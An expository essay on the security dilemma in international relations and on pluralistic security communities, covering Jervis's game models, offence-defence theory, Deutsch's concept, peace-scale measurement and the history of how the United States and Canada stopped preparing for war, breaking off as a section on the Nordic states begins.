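# Pluralistic security communities and whether security dilemmas can dissolve

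## What is a security dilemma, and what is a pluralistic security community?

A pluralistic security community is a group of independent states whose people reliably expect to settle all their disputes without war. Its members keep their own governments and armies and still have quarrels, but they no longer prepare to fight one another. The usual examples are the United States and Canada, the Nordic states, and Western Europe since the Second World War. These communities puzzle political scientists because a long tradition in their field holds that independent states can never fully trust each other. That tradition centres on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to become safer make other states less safe, so states that want only safety may still arm against each other.

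### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them, a condition compatible with a good deal of order. John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced the security dilemma to this condition. In his account, groups that live side by side without a common authority have to worry that others will attack, dominate or annihilate them. Even if none of them wants conquest, each gathers power to escape the power of the rest, which makes the rest less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst in turn.

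Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described the security dilemma in the form most later scholars know. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but states have few precautions that are so harmless to others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, British leaders saw it as a threat. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the Germans also knew that in any quarrel their colonies and trade would be vulnerable to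 the Royal Navy, whatever the British intended.

Uncertainty about the future makes the problem worse, because even if a government is sure that its neighbour is peaceful today, the neighbour's leaders cannot bind their successors. In *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Booth and Wheeler (2008) divide the resulting predicament into two steps. Leaders must first judge whether the other side's new weapons are for protection or attack, and then decide whether to respond with a show of strength or with reassurance. Leaders who wrongly suspect another state can turn it into an enemy, but trusting it wrongly can leave their own country open to coercion. Booth and Wheeler reserve the term "security paradox" for the case in which two defensive states frighten each other into hostility, which many other writers call the security dilemma.

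How a state should respond to a neighbor depends on what kind of state the neighbor is. A security-seeking state wants only to keep what it has, while a greedy state would take more if it safely could. Charles Glaser uses "greedy" in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) instead of "expansionist" or "aggressive" because a frightened state may also seize territory. In the 1930s, many British leaders believed that the First World War had grown out of needless hostility, and they treated Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate. Jervis observes that their policy would have suited a satisfied Germany, but that against the actual Germany it helped destroy Europe.

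Randall Schweller, another political scientist, went further in 1996, arguing that where a greedy state exists there is a threat but no security dilemma. Glaser disagrees, and there is a practical reason to side with him. Governments seldom know for certain whether the state they face is greedy, and a security-seeker that arms against a suspected aggressor can look greedy to everyone else.

### The Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma

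Jervis used two simple games to work out when states escape the security dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau, several hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which gives him a smaller meal and leaves the others with nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that a companion will leave has a reason to leave first, and if he voices his suspicion, he gives the others the same reason.

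In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. For two states, "cooperate" (C) can mean holding back from arming and "defect" (D) can mean arming. In each pair of letters below, a state's own choice comes first and the other state's second.

| Outcome | What happens | Rank in the Stag Hunt | Rank in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | Both hold back | 1st | 2nd |
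| DC | This state arms while the other holds back | 2nd | 1st |
| DD | Both arm | 3rd | 3rd |
| CD | This state holds back while the other arms | 4th | 4th |

The Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ only in the order of the top two outcomes, but the effect is large. In the Stag Hunt, fear is the only reason to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players are also tempted to defect, and defecting is the only rational choice if they meet just once. Cooperation becomes possible if they expect to meet repeatedly. Two security-seeking states are naturally in a Stag Hunt. Glaser adds that a security-seeking state facing a greedy rival may end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because expansion then has some value to it as protection.

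Officials sometimes fail to consider the best outcome. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum about rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author weighed what would follow if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did. He never mentioned that neither might build, and so he recommended building.

Several things make two states more likely to cooperate with each other (CC). Jervis gives most weight to how little a state would lose if it cooperated and the other did not (CD). States are harder to kill than people, which is one reason international life is less nasty than a state of nature. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions. Austria, with strong powers on every side, could not wait, and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. The worst loss is independence,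 but even that matters less when the two countries share a culture or an ideology, because rule by the other would then change less.

Cooperation is more likely when peace brings large gains, and even more likely when each country comes to value the other's prosperity for its own sake. It is also more likely when exploitation brings little, for instance because the territory on offer would be expensive to garrison and hard to absorb. Cooperation usually becomes more likely as mutual defection (DD) becomes more harmful. But if a total breakdown is the worst outcome for both sides, they are playing Chicken, in which each tries to make the other back down. A country can then use large shared benefits as leverage, as de Gaulle did when he won concessions by threatening to break up the Common Market.

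Finally, each side must think the other is likely enough to cooperate, and how likely is enough depends on all the payoffs together. Inspection raises this confidence. So does dividing one large bargain into many small ones, because a side that cheats then gains little and reveals itself early.

### Offence, defence and the four worlds

These payoffs do not change what Jervis calls the heart of the problem, that making one state safer makes another less safe. He therefore asked when this stops being true, and found that two variables matter.

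One is the offence-defence balance, which is whether it is easier to attack and take territory or to defend it. Jervis divides this into two questions. The first is whether a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of defence. If it can, each buildup calls for a smaller reply, and the arms race dies out. The second is whether, with the forces now in place, it is better to strike first or to absorb the first blow. If it is better to strike first, a crisis can push two states satisfied with the status quo into war because each fears the other will attack sooner.

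The other variable is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Jervis's clearest example was the nuclear missiles of the 1970s. Land-based missiles could destroy cities in retaliation or destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so neither superpower could ignore the other's building programme. Submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were no use for hunting other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without alarming the other. When offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable, a peaceful state can arm without threatening anyone, and an aggressor's weapons purchases reveal its intentions.

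Combining the two variables gives four worlds.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 comes close. | The dilemma persists in a milder form, and peaceful states can often all feel safe. Most of history fits here. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | There is no dilemma, but aggression can succeed. States get warning and must keep watch. | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces. |

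Beliefs about weapons matter as much as the weapons themselves. European leaders before 1914 had watched Bismarck win quick, easy wars and expected more of the same, but trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defender. Jervis suggests that Europe would have been in the doubly stable world in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood their military technology.

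The scheme has critics. Booth and Wheeler report that strategists tend to dismiss the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, because defensive weapons can protect an attacker. Russian and Chinese planners, for example, have viewed American missile defence as cover for a disarming first strike. Glaser cites a 1995 paper in which James Fearon argued that the frequency of war across broad historical periods runs against the theory's predictions. Fearon's argument weakens the case for using the offence-defence balance to predict when wars will happen. It does less to undermine the point Glaser takes from Jervis, that anarchy is constant while the strength of the dilemma varies by place and period.

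Even the safest of the four worlds is not a security community, because its states are safe only while their neighbours cannot conquer them, and a new weapon could change that. Canada could not have held off an American invasion for long at any time in the twentieth century, yet for decades after the Second World War it did not arm itself to try, and neither military variable explains why.

### Deutsch's security community

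The term "security community" came from Richard Van Wagenen in the early 1950s. The political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues first developed the idea fully in 1957, in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area*. Adler and Barnett recount in *Security Communities* (1998) that Deutsch's team used the term for a group of people so integrated that there is "real assurance" that they will not fight each other physically and will settle their disputes some other way.

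Such a community can take two forms. In an amalgamated security community, formerly separate units have merged under one government and no longer expect war among themselves; Deutsch's example was the United States. In a pluralistic one, the governments stay legally independent. A merger alone does not create an amalgamated security community, since the American states had a common government in 1860 and were at war with each other a year later. Peace does not require a merger either. Deutsch's team had set out to study how political integration ends war, and came to regard the pluralistic form as "a more promising approach to the elimination of war over large areas".

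Members of a pluralistic security community share "dependable expectations of peaceful change". "Change" means that they still have disputes, over borders, fish or money, and that the outcome can alter who gets what, so a frozen status quo would not qualify. Adler and Barnett take "peaceful" to mean that states neither expect nor prepare for organised violence as a way to settle those disputes. This is a stricter test than the absence of war, since two states can go fifty years without fighting while each keeps a plan for invading the other.

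"Dependable" is harder to define. Deutsch refused to set a minimum number of years. He held that if people on both sides neither fear war nor prepare for it, how long they took to reach that point matters little, although a longer record may strengthen the habit. Adler and Barnett accept this but also look for deeply rooted habits of settling conflicts peacefully.

The definition does not require friendship, an end to rivalry, or an alliance. Researchers at EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, see no necessary connection between a security community and any treaty or international institution. Deutsch's team listed conditions that help such communities form, including compatible political values, but these are claims about causes, not part of the definition.

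### Managed, suppressed or dissolved

Neighbouring states can be at peace for different reasons. Their security dilemma may be managed through deterrence or arms control, suppressed by a stronger outside power, or dissolved, meaning that neither side still sees the other's forces as a threat.

The 1922 naval agreements between the United States and Japan are a good example of a managed dilemma. The United States could not defend the Philippines without being able to threaten Japan's home islands. Jervis explains that in the Washington treaties, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, except Hawaii. Each side gained some safety at home and lost some ability to attack. But the agreement was based on relative fleet size, and both navies kept comparing their fleets. Japanese admirals objected strongly in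 1930 when their civilian leaders accepted a ratio for lighter ships, and by the end of 1941 the two countries were at war.

Hungary and Romania during the Cold War illustrate a suppressed security dilemma. They had fought in 1919 and contested Transylvania through the Second World War. After 1945 the Soviet Union dominated both, and neither could have gone to war over Transylvania without Moscow's permission. Their peace is therefore little evidence of what Hungarians and Romanians would have expected of each other had they been left alone. A sceptic can make the same objection about Western Europe, where American troops and guarantees have been present since the 1940s.

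The same region, Western Europe, is the leading candidate for a dissolved dilemma. Ole Wæver (1998), in *Insecurity, security, and asecurity in the West European non-war community*, describes how its governments gradually stopped treating one another as security problems. By the 1990s these states no longer feared one another militarily. Wæver did not think this was permanent, and warned that framing new issues such as migration as security problems could start to undo it. Booth and Wheeler write that European Union members do not target each other and that war among them has become practically unthinkable, but that some uncertainty about the future remains in all human relations. So a dissolved dilemma cannot mean perfect certainty. Danes do not know who will govern Sweden in 2060, but Danish planners do not treat the Swedish army as a danger in the meantime.

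The three cases differ in how one neighbour would react if the other doubled its army. If the dilemma were managed, the neighbour would be alarmed and respond. If it were suppressed, the alarm might stay hidden until the outside power left. If it had dissolved, the neighbour might ask what the money was for, or even be pleased.

### The claim at issue

Many realists, who explain world politics chiefly by power and anarchy, doubt that a security dilemma can dissolve. Adler and Barnett summarize their view as saying that war is like rain, not constant but always to be expected. Balances of power, alliances, a dominant state or deterrence may prevent it for a while. Stephen Walt, a realist critic, called shared identity "a weak reed" on which to rest a forecast of peace, since loyalties shift and family quarrels are often the most bitter. Barry Posen, quoted by Booth and Wheeler, stated the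 underlying rule that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible".

If anarchy alone caused the security dilemma, pluralistic security communities could not exist. Anarchy, the absence of a common government, exists between every pair of independent states, including the United States and Canada, so every pair would face the dilemma in some form. Amalgamated communities are consistent with the realist view, because a merger ends anarchy between the states that merge. But one well-established case of independent states dissolving the dilemma would show that anarchy is not sufficient to cause it. The realist's best reply is that in such cases the dilemma has only been managed or suppressed.

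Posen's rule is also weaker than it sounds. Glaser points out that uncertainty by itself gives a state no new information, and so no reason to think worse of a neighbour than before. He adds that habitually assuming the worst leads to needlessly provocative policies. Jervis, whose whole argument starts from anarchy, noted an exception to the dilemma. Although no authority stood above them, Britain and France each felt safer when the other increased its arms after Hitler came to power, because each saw the other as a likely ally. But they shared an enemy, and such an alliance can end once the enemy is gone. The harder cases are those in which neighbours stay unafraid of each other without a common enemy.

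## How can anyone tell that war has become unthinkable?

Denmark and Sweden have not fought each other since 1814. That alone is weak evidence that they no longer expect war with each other, because most pairs of states have been at least as peaceful. Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo point out that most wars are between neighbours, and that a pair like Bolivia and Chad is unlikely to fight whatever kind of government either has.

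### Why a long peace proves little

Even between neighbours, a long peace is weak evidence that war has become unthinkable. Two states that run a 1 per cent risk of war every year still have a 60 per cent chance of getting through fifty years without one. From fifty years of peace alone, we can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only annual risks above about 6 per cent. Ruling out risks above 1 per cent would take roughly three hundred years of peace. These calculations assume that the risk never changes. If it does, the early years are an even poorer guide to the risk next year.

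Combining evidence from many pairs of states is of limited help. Western Europe contains dozens of pairs, but American troops, a common Soviet enemy and growing wealth affected all of them at once, so they are not separate tests. A similar difficulty affects the debate over whether war is declining worldwide. Steven Pinker and others think that modern moral attitudes have made states less willing to start wars. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed, and defended his reading of the data in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

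The most informative cases are pairs of states that can hurt each other and have done so, usually neighbours or great powers. France and Germany are one such pair. Diehl (2016), in *Thinking about Peace*, counts them as severe rivals for much of the late nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth. One or two old clashes are not enough, because it is common for states to quarrel for a while and then stop. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), identified 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and classed only 63 as enduring. A lack of fighting between old enemies may also be only a stalemate. The United States and North Korea have had no sustained fighting since 1953, but Diehl argues that this does not make their relations peaceful.

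### A scale from rivalry to security community

In *The Puzzle of Peace* (2016), Gary Goertz, Paul Diehl and Alexandru Balas tried to grade relationships on a five-class scale instead of counting wars. Klein, Goertz and Diehl had tried out the idea earlier in *The Peace Scale* (2008).

*Tracking the Evolution of Conflict* (Goertz, Diehl and colleagues, 2023) excludes most pairs of states. In its terms, two states have a "relationship" only if their governments have significant and continuing dealings, for example through a shared border, an alliance or a hostile competition. Business between private firms does not count. Belize and Namibia have no relationship in this sense, and no real possibility of a war. The book lists 2,631 relationships from 1900 to 2015. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 possible pairs, so at most about one pair in seven is in the data.

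Coders then place each relationship on the scale. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Puzzle of Peace*, they consider whether the two states have war plans, whether they clash, whether they have settled their main disputes, how they communicate, what kind of diplomacy they conduct and what agreements they have signed. Several of the examples below come from the charts in Our World in Data's *Number of country-pairs with 'security community' relationship* (2025), which uses a newer version of the data that runs to 2020.

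| Class | What relations are like | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Severe rivalry | Each side sees an enemy, expects hostility to continue and often uses force | India and Pakistan since 1947 |
| Lesser rivalry | Enmity and unsettled disputes remain, but clashes are rarer and milder | Colombia and Venezuela, 1900–1982 |
| Negative peace | The main disputes are over or less acute and force is rare, but war plans may remain | Egypt and Israel since 1989 |
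| Warm peace | Force is "unthinkable", there is no major territorial grievance, and both sides have ways to settle disputes | Argentina and Brazil since 1986 |
| Security community | As in warm peace, with joint institutions, harmonised policies and a shared identity as well | France and Germany since 1992 |

Allies do not always have peaceful relations. Greece and Turkey both belong to NATO, but Diehl still classes them as rivals because of their confrontations over Cyprus and the Aegean. States can also remain at peace despite disputes. Britain and Spain have done so while disputing Gibraltar, as have the United States and Canada while arguing over fishing limits.

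The overall trend is towards peace. Diehl, Goertz and Gallegos (2021) found in *Peace data* that between 1900 and 2015 the number of rivalries fell and the number of security communities rose. Warm peace appeared only after the Second World War, and negative peace remains the most common class. Our World in Data's *War and Peace* adds that the share of peaceful relationships also rises if one includes the pairs of countries that the dataset leaves out because they have no relationship, such as Belize and Namibia. In any one year, however, fewer than 1 per cent of relationships change class.

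On this scale, the United States and Canada became a security community only in 1987, thirty years after Deutsch's book, and France and Germany only in 1992. Nobody thinks that France might have attacked Germany in 1991. The dates match the conclusion of the free-trade talks between Washington and Ottawa and the signing of the Maastricht Treaty, which suggests that the coders used treaties to date the change. Diehl says that warm peace and security community differ "more in degree than in kind", and that joint institutions account for most of the difference. When Goertz and colleagues turned the scale into a measure of conflict running from 0 to 1,000, they gave both classes a baseline of 0. For anyone asking whether war has become unthinkable, the important threshold is therefore the one between negative and warm peace. Goertz and colleagues take "unthinkable" to mean a probability of zero.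 No record of peace, however long, could establish that, so the coders have to infer it from how the two governments deal with each other.

The 2023 measure also improves on a plain count of armed incidents. The standard data include every threat, display or use of force by one government against another, so a navy's seizure of a foreign trawler may be counted alongside two armies exchanging fire. For clashes short of war, Goertz and colleagues rate each side's conduct from 1 (no military action) to 4 (use of force) and multiply the two ratings. Force that meets only a diplomatic protest scores 4, while force on both sides scores 16. The victim's reaction therefore counts as much as the original act, which is sensible because a government that answers a seizure with only a protest probably does not see it as the start of a war.

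The scale is a weak forecasting tool because relationships seldom change. A forecast of no change every year would be right more than 99 per cent of the time but would miss every turn for the worse. The classes can still help in judging where trouble is possible. Our World in Data's *Number of country-pairs with 'negative peace' relationship* (2025) gives Finland and Russia as an example of negative peace since 1944, with war plans still in place. That classification looks right in hindsight, since Finland joined NATO in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

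Judgements about whether relations are improving have been less accurate. In 2016 Diehl interpreted growing trade between China and Taiwan, and a meeting of their leaders, as first steps towards positive peace. China has since repeatedly held large military exercises around the island. An unsettled territorial claim may be a better warning sign. In *Border settlement and the movement toward and from negative peace*, Owsiak, Diehl and Goertz (2017) studied pairs of states from 1946 to 2001 and found that those with settled borders were more likely to reach negative peace and less likely to fall back into rivalry.

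The scale also gives every relationship the same weight, although a hundred friendly pairs of small states would not make up for one war between the United States and China. Tønnesson, a PRIO researcher who reviewed the book, complained that until page 209 it treats all states as equal and so ignores how rivalry between great powers could end world peace.

### Signs on the ground

Deutsch looked for evidence in everyday traffic between countries, such as trade, migration, tourism and student exchanges. His crucial test was whether these flows grew faster between two societies than within them. Adler and Barnett think this emphasis on quantity led him to overlook the social relations behind the numbers, such as whether people sending letters across a border are writing to relatives or to debt collectors.

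Adler and Barnett look more closely at governments and armies, and describe security communities as growing in three stages. In the nascent stage, governments begin to coordinate on security for reasons such as a common threat or saving money, usually without planning to build a community, and each still checks up on the other. In the ascendant stage, contacts multiply, armed forces start to work together and fear declines. By the mature stage, both sides take it for granted that they will settle disputes peacefully. Some mature communities share little more than that expectation, while others also integrate their armed forces and let people move freely across their borders.

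Several signs help an observer to place a pair on this path, and each can mislead:

- **Unfortified borders.** A country that leaves its border open may trust its neighbour, or may have concluded that defending it is hopeless.
- **No war plans against each other.** Plans are secret, so outsiders often learn of them decades late. Staff officers also plan for remote contingencies, as American and Canadian officers did for a war with each other in the 1920s and 1930s.
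- **Shared intelligence.** Adler and Barnett (1996), in *Governing Anarchy*, define trust as committing to an exchange before you know how the other side will reciprocate, and handing over secrets fits that well. But governments also share secrets with partners they distrust when they have an enemy in common.

A harder problem is that a dominant power can produce many of these signs by force. An observer using this checklist in 1967 could have found many of them in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Its members planned together for war against NATO, shared intelligence, named the same enemy and talked constantly of fraternity. In 1968 Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded Czechoslovakia, a fellow member. The checklist works only if the observer also asks whether a dominant power would have stopped a war between members, and whether that power is still there. Hungary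 and Romania did not fight over Transylvania after Soviet power collapsed, which is better evidence than their peace before the collapse. But both were trying to join NATO, which gave them another reason to avoid war.

It is also not entirely clear what would count against a claim that two states form a security community. Deutsch ruled out only "large-scale" physical force. Adler and Barnett think that tolerating small-scale force stretches the idea too far, but they concede that two members might go to war without ending the community, just as a village remains a village after a murder. If so, a researcher needs to say beforehand what would end the community, or no event could prove the claim wrong. The signs help because governments can reverse them before any shooting starts. New fortifications or a halt to intelligence sharing would give a warning that a count of wars could not.

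### Asecurity

Wæver, writing in Adler and Barnett's volume, emphasized how governments talk. He called a state that sees a threat secure if it has an adequate answer and insecure if it does not. He used "asecurity" for a third condition, in which a state does not think of another state in terms of threats at all. On this view, West Germany in 1980 was fairly secure against the Soviet Union and asecure towards the Netherlands.

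This is why the word "security" can mislead. A treaty that guarantees each side against attack by the other is evidence of security, and so also evidence that somebody still worries about an attack. A researcher following Wæver would instead check whether the possibility of attack had disappeared from defence reviews, parliamentary debates and budget requests, and whether arguments over farm prices or interest rates had taken its place.

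Governments may also have other reasons for not publicly calling a neighbor a threat. Hungarian and Romanian officials could say little in public about Transylvania while Moscow disapproved, and allies may keep quiet about each other out of politeness. The absence of public alarm is therefore most convincing as evidence in countries with a free press and an opposition that could gain votes by raising the alarm. If no party in the Dutch parliament tries to frighten voters about the German military, it is probably because this would not work.

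A loss of asecurity can give early warning, because leaders usually have to describe something as a threat before they can mobilise money and troops against it. But the warning may be short, since a single leader can revive talk of a threat in one speech, as when an American president began calling control of Greenland a matter of national security.

### What officials do without thinking

The political scientist Vincent Pouliot thought that scholars of security communities paid too much attention to what people consciously believe. In *The Logic of Practicality* (2008) he drew on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who held that much of what people do comes from practical know-how that they rarely put into words. For example, invasion never occurs to a Belgian diplomat in a dispute with the Netherlands, so the diplomat never has to reject it as unwise or wrong. Pouliot's test for a security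 community is therefore whether officials on both sides treat diplomacy as the self-evident way to handle their disputes.

A security dilemma has dissolved, rather than merely being managed, when war is unthinkable. Where two states deter each other, someone in each capital has considered an attack and decided against it. To find out which case applies, a researcher has to talk to the officials who handle relations between the two states and notice what they take for granted and what they feel they must justify.

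Pouliot did this with NATO and Russian officials for a later book, *International Security in Practice* (2010). He concluded that diplomacy between them had become normal but not self-evident. Four years later Russia seized Crimea. His test had not predicted that, but it had kept him from mistaking a decade and a half of regular meetings for a security community. This one success does not show that the method is reliable, and many people who did not use Bourdieu's theory also doubted that NATO and Russia trusted each other.

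Asking an officer whether war with a neighbour is conceivable prompts the officer to imagine it, which makes interviews a flawed way to test whether war has become unthinkable. Pouliot's test also works best on career diplomats and soldiers, who have spent years acquiring the same habits. But political leaders decide whether to threaten or use force, and many come from outside these professions and leave office before they acquire those habits. A researcher who wanted warning of trouble would have to study these leaders as well.

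## How did the United States and Canada, and the Nordic states, stop preparing for war with each other?

Karl Deutsch's first example of a pluralistic security community was the United States and Canada, whose border he thought had lost its defences by 1819. That date is about fifty years too early. The Canadian military historian Stacey (1996) pointed out in *The Undefended Border* that the two sides built more forts along the border in the half-century after 1817 than in any other period of North American history. They expected another war and several times came close to one.

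### The defended border, 1812–1871

Britain still governed Canada when the United States invaded it in 1812. The invasion failed, and Stacey gives most of the credit to a few regiments of British regulars and to British control of the Great Lakes, which carried Canada's supplies. When an American squadron won Lake Erie in 1813, Britain immediately lost the western part of what is now Ontario. On Lake Ontario neither commander would fight unless he was sure of winning, so both kept building ships. By the end of the war the British flagship there was more powerful than Nelson's *Victory*, although nearly all its guns and fittings had to be brought from England and up the rapids of the St Lawrence. The Americans were building two ships that would have been the largest in the world.

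Congress laid up the American lake fleet as soon as peace came. Britain kept several ships in service and talked of building more, which alarmed the American government. James Monroe, then secretary of state, proposed a limit, and in 1817 Richard Rush and Charles Bagot exchanged the notes now called the Rush-Bagot Agreement. Each side could keep one warship on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. No ship could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one gun.

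The limits were equal but favoured the Americans. Without fleets, the side with more people nearby would win a war, and the British commodore on the lakes protested for this reason. Stacey thinks that if Britain had accepted similar American proposals in 1782 or 1794, it would have lost Canada within weeks in 1812. He can only guess why London agreed in 1817, but he thinks the most likely reasons are that Parliament would not have paid for a building race and that Britain might not have won one so far from home. Both sides could keep their existing ships in storage, and as a hedge the Admiralty kept repairing those at Kingston until 1831, by which time their unseasoned timber had rotted.

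The Rush-Bagot agreement did not cover forts, and military spending shifted to land. Britain spent about a million pounds on the Rideau Canal, finished in 1832, so that supplies could reach Kingston without using the stretch of the St Lawrence that American troops could cut off. It also built a citadel at Quebec and a large fort at Kingston. The Americans worried more about the Royal Navy, which had helped burn Washington in 1814. Congress voted more than $8 million for fortifications between 1816 and 1829, but only about $200,000 went to the Canadian border. Half of that paid for a fort at Rouse's Point, New York, where surveyors found in 1818 that the site was on the Canadian side of the border.

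Most of these fortifications were defensive and easy to distinguish from an invasion force, which in Jervis's scheme should have made the security dilemma mild. But the war scares continued because the two sides still had conflicts to settle. Americans helped Canadian rebels in 1837, and a boundary dispute between Maine and New Brunswick led to troop deployments in 1839. From 1844 to 1846 the two governments quarrelled over Oregon. In 1861, during the American Civil War, a Union warship took two Confederate envoys off a British ship, and Britain ordered about 11,000 soldiers across the Atlantic. In 1864 Confederates based in Canada raided a town in Vermont, and Washington gave notice that it would end the Rush-Bagot agreement, though it reversed the decision before the six-month notice period ended.

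Earlier treaties had drawn most of the boundary, and the Treaty of Washington in 1871 removed the most dangerous of the remaining disputes. Britain agreed to arbitrate American claims for the damage done by the *Alabama*, a Confederate raider built in a British shipyard. In November 1871 the British garrison left Quebec after 112 years. Canada cut its defence spending by two-thirds over the next five years, and the United States stopped paying for its border forts, some of which became dance halls. In 1873 a British guarantee for a loan to build Canadian forts became a guarantee for a railway. The treaty did not mention armaments. Stacey argues that the two sides disarmed "simply because there was no longer any serious international disagreement".

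### Did trust or British weakness keep the peace?

Stacey's explanation accounts well for why the forts emptied, but they stayed empty even when new quarrels arose. Sean Shore tried to explain why in *No Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a chapter in Adler and Barnett's volume.

In Shore's account, the United States and Canada disarmed for selfish reasons. Canada had governed itself since 1867 and hoped that Britain would pay for its defence, while Britain hoped that Canada would. American voters disliked standing armies. Many Americans wanted to annex Canada, but most of them thought it would join the Union voluntarily and that conquering fellow English-speakers would be shameful. Canadians then took the empty forts as a sign that war was unlikely. In 1880 the prime minister, John A. Macdonald, told an imperial defence inquiry in secret that war between England and the United States was "in the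 highest degree improbable", unless it arose from causes unconnected with Canada. From about 1910 politicians and historians in both countries began to describe North Americans as a peaceable people, unlike Europeans, and talk of war became disreputable.

Shore argues that the unguarded border was a cause of trust. Adler and Barnett expected the opposite order, in which states first cooperate against a common threat, then come to trust each other, and only later stop guarding the border.

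The demobilisation of the Union army was a better signal of peaceful intent than empty forts. Forts are for defence, so a country planning an invasion could also leave them empty. The Union army had over a million men in May 1865, but for most of the next thirty years the United States kept about 27,000 soldiers, nearly all of them fighting Native Americans in the West. It would have had to raise a new army in full view to invade Canada.

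The rival account explains the peace by unequal power, with the weaker side giving the stronger side what it wanted. After the Union's victory, British statesmen concluded that they could not defend Canada, and the rise of Germany gave them reason to bring their troops home. Disraeli had asked "what is the use of these colonial deadweights which we do not govern?" Britain then repeatedly gave way. When President Cleveland threatened war in 1895 over the boundary between Venezuela and British Guiana, Britain, which already faced other rivals, backed down. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on who owned the inlets of the Alaskan coast voted with the Americans, which infuriated Canadians.

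Britain's behaviour fits the rival account well, and Shore accepts much of that account for the 1870s. It explains less well why the United States left Canada alone once the British army had gone. The Royal Navy could still have blockaded American ports, and that threat must have had some effect. But fear of Germany cannot have kept the border quiet in the 1920s, when the German fleet had been sunk and Britain and the United States were quarrelling over the size of their navies. Canada built no new forts against the Americans in that decade. British weakness probably explains how the peace began, but Shore's account better explains why it lasted.

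Another objection to Shore is that Canadians may have been resigned rather than trusting. No Canadian army could have stopped a determined American invasion, so there was little point in paying for one. Macdonald also had a motive to play down the danger, since admitting it might have forced him to spend money on defence. In 1895 the Canadian government responded to Cleveland's threat by deciding to buy modern rifles for a militia that still carried weapons issued in 1866, though many ordinary Canadians dismissed the threat as electioneering.

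The evidence is stronger after 1900. Theodore Roosevelt sent troops to Alaska during the boundary dispute, but Stacey finds no sign that the Canadian prime minister, Wilfrid Laurier, ever thought either side would use force. Laurier is said to have told the new British commander of the militia that he need not take it seriously, because the Monroe Doctrine protected Canada. In the first three years of the First World War, Canada sent nearly half a million soldiers and almost all its heavy artillery to Europe, though the United States was neutral for most of that time. Canadian leaders did worry that German-American saboteurs would attack from across the border, but they assumed that the American government meant them no harm.

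Britain therefore managed the security dilemma in North America until 1871, with forts and regular troops on land and the Royal Navy at sea. The dilemma faded over the next thirty years and had dissolved by 1914. The United States and Canada had no common enemy to push them together in that period, and their defence pact came a generation later.

### Why both armies still wrote war plans

In the 1920s a Canadian staff officer, Colonel James "Buster" Brown, worked on Defence Scheme No. 1, a plan for war with the United States. Canadian columns would strike first into the northern states to delay an invasion until British help arrived. The American army had its own plan, War Plan Red, for war with Britain and Canada.

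These plans need explaining if war had become unthinkable by 1914. The historian Henry Gole, whom Shore cites, found that American officers ran exercises on Plan Red regularly from 1905 to 1940, mainly as training. Only Britain had the navy and the nearby bases to justify a maximum American effort in the North Atlantic, so students who wanted to practise one had to pretend Britain was the enemy. Brown meant his plan more seriously, but neither government changed its border forces to suit either plan.

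A row in 1935 is more revealing than the plans, because politicians and the public took part in it. Two American generals gave secret testimony to Congress. One wanted an air base near the Canadian border, disguised as a stopping place for transcontinental flights, and the other feared that Canada might join an enemy coalition or fall to one. When Congress published the testimony, Franklin Roosevelt rebuked the generals and newspapers condemned them. The *Montreal Gazette* reported that people were inclined to laugh. The *Ottawa Citizen* defended the base, arguing that Canada's neglect of its own coasts was forcing the Americans to act. An air defence bill passed, but the White House had made clear that it would not plan for war with Canada unless Germany or Japan had conquered Canada first.

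In August 1940, after the fall of France, Roosevelt and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, met at Ogdensburg, New York, and set up a Permanent Joint Board on Defence, although only Canada was then at war. By 1946 the two governments had reinterpreted the Rush-Bagot agreement so that either could station naval training ships on the Great Lakes if it told the other beforehand. Stacey remarks that by then each was content for the other to put as many ships there as it liked.

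### The Nordic states: a peace imposed in 1814

In *Nordic Peace* (2004), Wiberg counts sixty wars involving the Nordic countries in the five centuries that ended with Napoleon, including civil wars and wars with outsiders. Many were between Denmark, which ruled Norway, and Sweden, which ruled Finland, over who would dominate the region. The Danish crown used the fortresses on Norway's side of the border for attack as well as defence.

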